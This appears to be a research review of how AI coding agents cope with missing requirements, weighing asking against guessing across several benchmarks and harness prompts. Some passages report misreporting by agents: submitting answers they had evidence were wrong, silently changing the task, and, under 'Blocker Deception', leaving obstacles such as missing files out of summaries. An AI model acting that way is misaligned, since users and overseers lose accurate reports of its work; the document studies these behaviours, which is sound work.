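The effect of reward on guessing is well supported in small models, but it is an inference that the same effect explains the behaviour of large commercial agents. Chen and colleagues attribute their blocked agents' persistence to training for completion, though they compared finished models and did not vary the training. A proper test would train the same coding agent twice, with and without credit for stopping, and then count how often each version guesses about missing intent.

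### Nobody to ask

The instructions in a harness can also tell an agent not to ask. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes a standard prompt telling the model to have a "bias to action", make reasonable assumptions if details are missing, and not end its turn with questions "unless truly blocked". OpenAI refined an earlier version of this prompt against internal tests that measured, among other things, bias for action. For evaluations, the guide recommends increasing autonomy or asking for a non-interactive mode, though it also says that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable".

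*Collaboration Style* (2026), a template in the open-source code of Codex, has an "Execute" mode in which the agent must not ask the user for missing information. Instead, it must make a sensible assumption, continue, and briefly state the assumption in its final message.

Claude Code may have had similar instructions. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco asked the agent why it kept doing things nobody had requested. It responded with a passage from its system prompt stating that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task" and that it should go ahead with reversible actions. This evidence comes from the agent itself, which may not have reported its prompt accurately. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) compares the two harnesses' prompts, and both appear to be moving towards more autonomy.

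In benchmark runs there is often no person to ask. Documentation for the open-source harness OpenHands shows evaluators how to add a function that supplies a fake user's replies. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) notes that models get one attempt at a task, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

But many agents do have a way to ask. Claude Code has a tool for putting questions to the user, and Codex has interactive modes. When Chen and colleagues gave their blocked agents a tool for handing the task to a human, the share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, with no change to the models. The tool also caused a few agents to give up on tasks they could have finished. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it and hardly improved, so the harness explains only part of the behaviour. The experiment also doesn't show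 whether agents would use such a tool when a rule is missing and no error message reveals it.

### The case for guessing

Agents that ask too often delay the work. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. If the user left it running overnight, it could sit idle until morning. The guide suggests telling the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them, and to stop only if the scope changes significantly, it is blocked, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is destructive or irreversible. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, which reduces the delay.

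Stating an assumption can be better than asking, depending on how carefully people read the agent's summaries. In the five-hour example, suppose the developer notices a wrong assumption during review and fixes it in half an hour. Guessing then adds an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 hours, less than the 0.25 hours a question takes. But if the developer overlooks half of the wrong assumptions, and each of those still adds five hours, the average rises to 0.55 hours and asking would have been better.

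Agents also complete many tasks despite missing information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewrote issues from SWE-bench Verified to leave out between one and three kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour. On 700 of these, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with full information to 23.7% when it asked no questions. Despite this large drop, it still succeeded more than half as often as with full information. Correct guesses probably explain only some of these successes, since an agent can sometimes recover an error message by running the code. Trinh and colleagues' benchmark can't show how often guesses are right in ordinary work, because it includes only tasks that models almost never passed without asking.

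Some questions are also useless. In the same study, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig found that additional questions often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. Users can't be expected to answer a question like "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" If a question has a chance *a* of getting a useful answer, the agent should ask when *a*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *q*. In the five-hour example, *a* must be more than 25%.

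The invoice agent, by contrast, had no particular reason to doubt its guess. If it put the chance of a hidden rule at 2%, and a mistake would waste five hours, guessing would lose 0.1 hours on average, while asking would take 0.25. An agent that followed the asking rule perfectly would have gone ahead. However, it could have seen in the code that the tax report used the same function, and errors in tax records can be expensive. If it had put the loss at 40 hours, even a 2% risk would have meant losing 0.8 hours on average, enough to justify a question. The developer who made the request didn't know the rule, so the question would also have had to reach one of the two people who did.

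## Whether agents notice missing information and ask for it

An agent can decide whether to ask a question only if it suspects that something is missing. It then has to ask a question that brings out the missing information, and use the answer to write working code. The agent at the invoice company could have failed at any of these steps. It might have overlooked that the tax report used `list_invoices`. It might have asked "Are there any other requirements?", which probably wouldn't have reminded anyone of the tax office. Or it might have learned the rule and still broken the report with a careless edit.

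Agents seldom ask for clarification in ordinary use. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of real coding sessions, in which agents sought clarification 1–2% of the time, while users corrected or rejected their output 44% of the time. Many steps don't call for a question, and users reject work for many reasons, so these figures don't show how many corrections a question would have prevented. To measure that, researchers remove information from a task and let the agent question a simulated user, a language model that has the missing information.

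### Noticing that a request is vague

Vijayvargiya and colleagues built Ambig-SWE from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and tested models from 2024 and 2025. They told GPT-4o to summarise each issue and leave out enough detail that an agent could not solve the issue from the summary. In the Full setting, the agent gets the original issue and the developers' comments on it, and cannot ask questions. In the Hidden setting, it gets only the summary, and the prompt doesn't mention asking questions. In the Interaction setting, it gets the summary and an instruction to question a simulated user who has the full issue, the comments and the names of the files to change.

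A separate experiment measured whether agents noticed missing information. Each agent received either a full issue or a summary, at random, and could choose whether to ask questions. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and never about a full issue. The prompts differed in how strongly they encouraged questions. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest one told it that its success depended on having all the details.

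| Model | Prompt | Right decisions | Summaries it failed to ask about | Full issues it asked about needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 74% | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Neutral | 54% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Strong | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 48% | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 52% | 6% | 93% |
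| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 50% | 100% | 0% |

An agent that never asks scores 50%, and so does one that always asks. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Strong encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing, but the stronger prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 ask about more of the summaries and fewer of the full issues. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they would have counted an agent that read the code first and asked later as not asking.

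The summaries were an easy test because they were far vaguer than the originals. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real underspecified issues contain more code snippets, error messages and links than the summaries do. An agent could score well by reacting to short, vague text, but that would not have helped with the request to leave out cancelled invoices, which was short but clear.

Agents also do well when they only have to read a paragraph of text to notice what is missing. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made three vague versions of each of 750 small programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a loose one. The best of eleven agents, GPT5-Coder, asked about 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and had recovered 95% by the end of the conversation. These problems have no surrounding codebase, but in real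 projects an agent often can't see that something is missing until it has started work.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench around such gaps, which they call blockers. It has 150 software tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks. Some blockers are missing values, such as the one a parser should fall back on when it fails. Others are vague terms or contradictions. One software task requires any change to the default country to show up on the screen, but also requires the program to ignore such changes once the page has loaded.

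The answer to a blocker must not be in the repository or be a common default that an experienced developer would guess. The agent can ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

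Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks three questions, two of which hit different blockers. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.667 × 0.5 ÷ 1.167, or about 57%. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is about 14.5%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't raise its score much by asking about everything.

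The results for software tasks are below. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. With full information, the agent gets all the answers at the start.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed with `ask_human` | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
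| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |

Asking too few questions explains part of the collapse. The software tasks have 3.55 blockers on average, and each question can resolve at most one. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 1.5 questions per task, so in most tasks it could not have resolved every blocker even if each question had resolved one. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 per task, but only about a quarter of them addressed a blocker. It had the worst Ask-F1 of the four models and still passed the most tasks, since a useless question doesn't lower the pass rate.

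Pass rates also exaggerate the difference between models, because a single missed blocker or wrong guess is enough to fail a task. If a task has four independent blockers, an agent with a 35% chance of resolving each one resolves all four in 1.5% of attempts, while an agent with a 55% chance does so in 9%. GPT-5.5 did best of the later models on Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard, with a recall of 55% and a pass rate of 32% on the software tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15%, and Kimi K2.6 passed none.

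HiL-Bench can't show how often agents run into gaps like these, because it includes only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. An ordinary backlog probably contains far fewer tasks that are missing several details nobody could guess. The benchmark also has no fully specified tasks, so it can't show whether an agent asks unnecessary questions when nothing is missing.

In some failed runs, an agent had evidence of a problem and carried on. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. In 20 of the database failures, Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up even though it could ask. In eight of those 20, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. GPT-5.4 more often changed the task without appearing to notice. Asked about mentorship badges, it dropped "mentorship" and searched for any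 badge. In another run, it wrote a query using a column called `economic_resilience`, which, according to the documentation, did not exist in the database.

### Finding the right question

An agent that doesn't ask for missing information may be unable to think of the question, or it may be able to but not do so. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on which is the case. They tested agents on 419 programming problems with known gaps and 80 complete ones, and let each agent ask up to five questions. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked sensible questions but far too few of them. The problem needed 59% of the questions it asked, but it raised only 15% of the needed questions.

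Fang and colleagues then told the models to keep listing possible questions until they ran out of new ones. Within about four rounds, all four models had listed most of the needed questions, along with a great many useless ones. Once told to look for questions, the models had more trouble picking out the right ones than thinking of them.

CONTRA, the method Fang and colleagues propose, picks questions by experiment. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it makes up two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups reliably produce different output on at least one input. In the invoice case, it would keep "Should the list leave out draft invoices too?" because the two answers lead to different lists, but it would drop "Should the filter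 use a loop?" This roughly estimates whether a wrong guess would matter, which is half of the asking rule.

With this filter, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the needed questions, a big improvement that still left most of the gaps unaddressed. Half of the questions it asked were needed. The experiment may make the models look worse than they are in practice, because Fang and colleagues ran them with low reasoning effort on small, self-contained problems. But a filter like this would struggle with a real billing program. A question about cancelled invoices and the tax report would pass the test only if the model first thought of it and then ran the report as well as the list.

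Another approach is to have one agent look for missing information while another writes the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. The two agents together resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. They also asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. A single agent may be too focused on finishing an edit to question its own assumptions, though the result doesn't prove that this is the reason.

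The gain looks smaller in Fang and colleagues' retest. On average across their four models, adding a second agent raised the share of needed questions that got asked from 19% to 24%, but lowered the share of asked questions that were needed from 42% to 33%. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose only from 25.3% to 27.3%. The two studies' results are compatible because Edwards and Schuster counted finished tasks in real repositories, while Fang and colleagues counted questions about short problems. Splitting the work seems to help a little, but it doesn't solve the problem.

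King and Flanigan found a larger effect from a simple change in instructions. They also started from SWE-bench Verified, but replaced each issue with a short opening message, so the agent had to get the rest from a simulated user. Every version of the agent had the same tool for messaging the user. One version also listed the details it needed, such as the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug, and marked each as unknown until the user supplied it. With this version, GPT-5-mini solved 58.8% of tasks, up from 34.3% with the standard OpenHands agent, and GPT-5 solved 58.0%, up from 47.5%.

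GPT-5 is the stronger of the two models at programming, and it did better on the harder problems. It lost its overall lead partly because in some dialogues it asked many unnecessary questions, and in others it didn't follow up on a detail the user had left out. For most models in this study, asking more questions was associated with better results, though many of the questions didn't help.

What an agent asks matters more than how many questions it asks. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task when the prompt forced it to ask, and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four. They gained similar amounts of information, measured by comparing what the agent knew before and after asking. The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Given a summary that mentioned a method failing on certain input, both Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 asked which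 method, and the user could tell them. Llama asked about another bug, "Any known workarounds or temporary fixes?", and the user replied, "I don't have that information."

### Using the answer

Agents are better at using answers than at asking for them. In Ambig-SWE's Interaction setting, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 89% as many issues as it did with the full issue text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 only 54%. The paper's absolute scores for Sonnet 4 conflict, so the relative figure is safer. Because the agents were told to ask, these figures don't measure whether they notice missing information.

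Some of the weaker results came from agents that ignored what they had learned. When Qwen 3 Coder asked which files to change and the user told it, it often searched the codebase anyway and arrived at the same files. It resolved 52% of the tasks in which it had asked for file locations and 55% of the others. The lower rate may be because it asked about harder tasks, but in the logs it followed a fixed routine regardless of the reply.

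The most recent large test, *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is also the closest to commercial work. Its 100 tasks involve building new software and are based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some starting files. It questions a simulated client, who knows all the requirements, for as long as it chooses. It then builds the software with no further contact, and succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. Li and colleagues also tested two of the cheaper models without a client and, separately, with the complete requirements in writing.

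| | No contact with client | After questioning client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, single requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Asking closed about 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Without any contact with the client, the models hardly ever got a whole project right, but they still met more than a third of the single requirements, by inference from the files or by luck. Some of the missing information was also rather arbitrary, such as how the client would start the program and what format the output should take. A real client would mind mistakes in these, but could usually get them fixed quickly.

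GPT-6 Astra scored highest after questioning the client, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. Li and colleagues did not run these models with complete requirements, so it's unclear how many of their failures came from missing information and how many from the difficulty of the tasks. Luna's 75% suggests that difficulty accounts for a substantial share.

All nine models stopped asking questions early, even though there was no limit on how many they could ask. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. These figures exclude unusually short or long conversations. The agents worked out some of the remaining requirements from the files and from incomplete replies.

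When the client did explain a requirement in full, the agents mostly understood it. After the conversation, Li and colleagues quizzed a copy of each agent on the requirements. For fully explained requirements, between 2.8% and 6.4% of the answers were wrong, and a further 2.4% to 14.9% were incomplete. The agents also failed to implement some requirements that they could state correctly, which made up 6% to 8% of the total. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna explained in the quiz that the program should reject malformed historical data and accept an empty history. But its code converted the data to a list before checking it, which turned an invalid empty value into a valid one that the program accepted.

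Surprisingly, agents did worse in a variant of the experiment that let them go back to the client with questions while they were coding. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. They also did worse in the quiz. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers. Another possibility is that agents start coding too soon when they are free to do so, and ask fewer of the questions they should have asked first.

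This seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where many gaps can be found only by starting work. But an agent can explore without editing, and the agents in SWE-CLAR could inspect the files during the conversation. In an existing codebase, it would make sense for an agent to read widely and ask questions before changing anything. If a test run later revealed something new, the agent would still have to stop and ask, and the SWE-CLAR result suggests that current agents handle such interruptions badly.

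### Training agents to ask

Since models can think of good questions and can mostly use the answers, training them to ask looks promising. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning on 120 tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also gained the fraction of blockers it had found. For example, an agent that finds three of four blockers with three questions and asks two irrelevant ones gets 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45 points, while an agent that never asks gets zero.

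The training improved both the agent's questions and its pass rate on 30 unseen tasks, even though the reward didn't count task completion. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than a list of things to ask about databases.

This is encouraging, but 30 tasks is a small sample, and all the training tasks contained blockers, so the model never saw a case where it was best to ask nothing. It may have learned to recognise gaps, or partly just to assume they exist. A test on complete requests, like the one in Ambig-SWE, would distinguish the two.

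To reduce the number of questions, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained a small model with eight billion parameters to question a simulated user once, before a separate coding agent began. The reward favoured questions that were likely to affect the outcome and that a user could answer, and it discouraged repetition. The coding agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with either the small model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

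They estimated how strongly each kind of information was linked to success, to decide which questions were likely to affect the outcome. Error messages and similar details had the strongest link, ahead of guidance on how to implement the fix. Expected behaviour had a weaker link, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. A model trained this way may learn to ask for an error message more readily than for the purpose of the code. That is reasonable for fixing bugs, but an error message would not have revealed the tax office's rule.

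### Obstacles that agents do not report

An agent that decides not to ask can still tell the user what it was missing, but agents sometimes leave out even obvious problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

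A missing file usually produces an error message, so an agent that doesn't mention the missing file has probably seen the error and not reported it. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to. The same model may report fewer of them in a harness without such instructions. If a summary leaves out an obstacle the agent ran into, it isn't a reliable guide to the agent's assumptions either, since those produce no error messages.

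The newest models don't seem to have made steady progress here. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessors at filling in routine gaps and at asking when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI was describing its own product, but the model also got the highest score in SWE-CLAR's quiz, at 87.5%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model's successor solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is weak evidence because it rests on his own impressions and other users' reactions, but it fits with OpenAI's finding.

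### Users who always know the answer

Almost all the evidence that asking helps comes from tests with simulated users, who are better informed than most real ones. In HiL-Bench, a well-aimed question always gets the exact answer. In Ambig-SWE, the user has read the developers' comments and knows which files need changing. Ambig-SWE acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

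To keep its simulated user reliable, SWE-CLAR had a second model check every reply before the agent saw it. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, about 300 of which contained mistakes. So even with the complete requirements, the simulated user's first drafts were wrong for roughly 7% of questions, and a real client has no one checking their replies. These errors compound, as wrong guesses do. If an agent needs four answers and the user gets each one right 90% of the time, all four are correct in only 66% of tasks.

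Real people also work out what they want as they go. Li and colleagues found that in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest later. A simulated client has the final list from the start and never changes it. An interview before coding would probably work less well with a person who hadn't yet thought about, for example, refunds, or who changed their mind after seeing a first version.

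In other ways, simulated users make asking look less useful than it is. The tool in HiL-Bench rejects broad questions, and it addresses only one blocker when a question covers two. The simulated client in SWE-CLAR answers only what the agent asked. A helpful colleague would volunteer related information or pass the question on to someone who knew more.

In the invoice case, a simulated client would have had the tax office's rule on its list and would have revealed it if the agent had asked the right question. If the agent had asked the real developer whether anything else needed the cancelled invoices, the developer might have checked with the accountant, or might have said no. If the developer had said no, the agent would have made the same mistake with the developer's approval.

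## How often unstated requirements make agents fail in existing code

A simulated user can reveal only the gaps that researchers created or selected. In ordinary projects, people leave things out of requests without noticing, and Zhou and colleagues built SWE-RPG to measure how often agents fail as a result. The benchmark has 113 bug fixes and 50 new features, drawn from 31 Python and Java repositories. The agent gets the original request, which averages about 300 words, and a codebase that averages 273,000 lines, but it can't ask anyone questions.

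Zhou and colleagues started with more than 2,000 pairs of issues and merged pull requests but dropped most of them, often because they couldn't get the software to run or its tests gave unstable results, so the remaining tasks aren't a random sample of maintenance work. They may understate how often unstated requirements make agents fail, because according to *RealSWE* (2026), the requests people type to agents are typically far shorter and less structured than the GitHub issues in benchmarks.

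### What the requests left out

Zhou and colleagues asked ten experienced engineers from large technology companies what developers need to know before they start and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. From these interviews they derived six categories and 57 sample questions with answers. Agents running GPT-5.4 then read each issue, the repository and the merged pull request, and wrote questions and answers about anything that mattered to the developer's fix but was unclear from the issue. Another agent checked the answers against the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed them all. The tasks averaged 4.5 unstated requirements each.

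In the table, the OpenRefine example is real, and the others show what each category could look like in the invoice program.

| Category | Average per task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | The fix for tab-separated files must not change how OpenRefine handles comma-separated ones. |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | An invoice counts as paid only once the bank has confirmed the transfer. |
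| Technical context | 0.72 | The code must run on the old version of Python on the accountant's server. |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | `list_invoices` must return an empty list, not an error, for a customer with no invoices. |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | New filters belong in the shared query file. |
| Meaning of data structures | 0.54 | An empty status field means that the invoice is a draft. |

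### Where the runs failed

Zhou and colleagues combined three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. Each of the 18 configurations attempted every task twice, for a total of 5,868 runs. On average the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks.

For each failed run, a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the record of the agent's work with the unstated requirements and a reference plan. It then assigned the failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong.

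| Outcome | Share of all runs, lowest to highest configuration |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 17.8% to 49.7% |
| Failed first on requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Failed first on planning | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Failed first on writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

These percentages are shares of all runs, not of failures. Requirements and planning failures together average 46.7% of runs. Planning failures make up between 5.5% and 17.8%, so requirements failures must average between 28.9% and 41.2% of runs, or 42% to 60% of failures.

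The judge also checked whether each unstated requirement appeared anywhere in the agent's work. Agents in all three harnesses did best on functional intent and worse on details closer to the code. In Claude Code, they covered 54.2% of the requirements about code structure and naming, their weakest category. In Codex, they covered 42.0% of these and 41.9% of the requirements about the meaning of data. Agents can often infer this kind of requirement from neighbouring files, so they could probably have met many of the ones they missed.

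However, coverage may partly reflect how much an agent writes about its work. Agents covered only 43.8% of the reference plans' points about where to make the edit in OpenCode, compared with 79.7% in Claude Code, yet they resolved nearly the same share of tasks (33.0% in OpenCode and 32.8% in Claude Code). If they had known that much less about where to edit in OpenCode, they would probably have resolved fewer tasks there.

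### Whether requirements were really to blame

Classifying each failed run by its earliest mistake inflates the share attributed to requirements, because they come first. If an agent misses a requirement and also writes a bug, the run counts as a requirement failure. Suppose that requirements, planning and coding each go wrong in 30% of runs, independently. Then 30% of runs count as requirement failures, 21% (0.7 × 30%) as planning failures and 14.7% (0.7 × 0.7 × 30%) as coding failures.

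The published figures allow a rough correction for this. The agent got past both requirements and planning in 53.3% of runs. That includes the 31.5% that it resolved, so in the other 21.8% it failed on the code or for some other reason, such as a timeout. Even with the right requirements and plan, agents failed 41% of the time, which is at least as high as the 29% to 41% of runs in which they failed on requirements. Coding may therefore be as big an obstacle as requirements, even though fewer failures are attributed to it.

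To check the judge, people labelled 50 of the failed runs and agreed with it on 46. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The result suggests that the judge labels runs much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the missed requirement caused the failure. A missed requirement doesn't always break the code. In SWE-CLAR, Li and colleagues found that when an agent gave a wrong answer about a requirement, its code still passed the tests for that requirement 34% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 86% to 91% after a correct answer.

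The judge may also have faulted agents for missing requirements they had no way to know. As with OpenRefine, the repository may not have contained the answer when the request came in, and Zhou and colleagues didn't sort the requirements by whether an agent could have recovered them. The 24.5% to 46.0% therefore includes both requirements that an agent could have found by reading the repository better and those that only a person could have supplied.

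The most direct test would be to give the agents the missing answers and run them again. Zhou and colleagues didn't do this, but *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Agents took over a project partway through. In one condition, an agent got the project's whole message history, averaging about 187 messages, and had to work out which requirements still applied. In the other, it got a correct list of the requirements that the current request involved. The test used 37 tasks from seven projects, and the figures are averages over six configurations.

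| Check | With message history | With correct requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The project builds | 58.6% | 96.4% |
| Older requirements still hold | 51.4% | 91.0% |
| The requested change works | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| All three | 5.0% | 8.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents with correct requirements can tell what should stay the same but still struggle to make the change. The second claim is well supported, at least for these tasks, but the first is doubtful because every project already passed the first two checks before the agent touched it. An agent that submitted the project unchanged would have scored 100% on both and failed only the third. The improvement from 51.4% to 91.0% may therefore come partly from agents changing less. It may also come partly from more agents finishing in time, since a run that ended without a submission failed every check.

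Complete requirements helped much more in SWE-CLAR, though its tasks involved new software. *RealSWE* found that agents benefit particularly when a request states the desired behaviour and the reason for it. Missing requirements clearly cause failures, but the number of additional tasks an agent completes when given them depends on how hard the rest of the work is.

### Two rules that an agent never suspected

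*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what was holding an agent back by giving it more and more help. It used *KOCO-BENCH*, a benchmark that an overlapping team (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built from projects that rely on recent, specialised frameworks. The agent must use written descriptions to write 131 functions central to these projects. To make the descriptions clear, the benchmark's makers had an agent try to program from each one, and revised the text until people judged it complete.

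With DeepSeek-V3.2 in the OpenHands harness, the agent passed all the tests for 25 of the functions (19.1%). Jiang and colleagues then gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on, which raised the score to about 23%. Also giving it summaries of those dependencies, which the agent had written after exploring the repository, added only about one percentage point.

The agent still got some functions wrong, including `_create_rag_instance`, which sets up a search engine for a language model. The engine cuts documents into chunks, and an embedding service turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The service does the same with a user's question, and the engine looks for the chunks with the most similar numbers. This project's code first puts each question into a template, a fixed piece of text with a slot for the question. Chunks have to go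 through the same template, or their numbers won't match up properly with those of the questions. The agent sent the chunks without the template, which caused no error message but would have made search results worse.

The second rule required the function to register the engine's language model in a shared object called `llm_router`. Two later parts of the program, one that breaks up questions and one that composes answers, look up their model there. The agent passed the model directly to the engine, which worked, but didn't register it, so the later parts would have switched to a default model without warning.

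The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test. Jiang and colleagues report that the agent never looked for either rule and that its written reasoning shows no sign that it thought anything was missing. As at the invoice company, the agent wrote a reasonable function but caused damage in a part of the program it hadn't thought about.

### Learning the rules through practice

Jiang and colleagues have the agent practise in the codebase before it gets any real tasks. Their system, PRAXIS, picks out functions that contain project-specific rules, that many other functions call, or that call many others. For each one, a language model writes a description and test inputs. The system then deletes the function's body and has the agent rewrite it from the description.

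The system runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent every difference in the output. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its version, and if it still can't match the original, it sees the original code. It then turns the differences into short rules, each with a note of when it applies and the evidence for it.

PRAXIS attaches each rule to the function it came from and passes it to connected functions where it seems relevant. In later tasks, whenever the agent opens or edits a function, the harness shows the agent that function's rules, so it sees them even if it doesn't suspect they exist. None of the practice functions were among the 131 in the test.

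| Model, in OpenHands | Functions passed without the rules | Functions passed with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 (16.0%) | 56 (42.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 (19.1%) | 42 (32.1%) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 34 (26.0%) | 36 (27.5%) |

The rules helped all three models, but by very different amounts, and Qwen3.6-Plus's gain of two functions could easily be chance. Results also depended much on the harness. Without any rules, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 34 functions in SWE-agent, nine more than in OpenHands. That difference is over half of its gain from the rules, so some failures that looked like missing knowledge must have had another cause. Gains were also smaller on a benchmark of scientific software bugs, where PRAXIS raised the share fixed from 27.2% to 31.2%.

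### Whether the knowledge was really absent

Jiang and colleagues call these rules tacit knowledge, which they say "exists only in developers' minds" and rarely appears in the repository. But their method suggests that the repository does contain evidence of these rules, because the agent learns by comparing its code with the original and so can only learn rules that the original code already follows.

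Jiang and colleagues also tested a version of PRAXIS without the practice, in which the agent extracted rules directly from the source code. DeepSeek-V3.2 then passed 36 functions, down from 42, so it kept 11 of the 17 it had gained. This shows that reading the source code recovers a good deal of tacit knowledge, although Jiang and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that it can't. PRAXIS probably helped most by finding rules in advance and giving them to the agent at the right moment.

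A patient reader could also have worked out the two rules in the search engine by following connections in the code. No file stated the rules, so the intent was missing, but the template was in the code that handled questions, and later parts of the program read from `llm_router`. Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 rules that PRAXIS extracted, and classed 35% as business rules and 24% as patterns for using the project's interfaces. Those patterns aren't intent, and not knowing them is closer to ordinary unfamiliarity with the code.

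Practice might have prevented the invoice company's problem. If the agent had practised on the tax report and left out the cancelled invoices, its output would have differed from the original, and it would have written a rule that the report includes them. PRAXIS could have passed this rule along to `list_invoices` and shown it to the agent when it opened that function. The agent still wouldn't have known about the tax office, or whether the company included cancelled invoices on purpose. Practice teaches an agent what the code does, including behaviour nobody intended, so it is most useful when the safe choice is to keep that behaviour unchanged.

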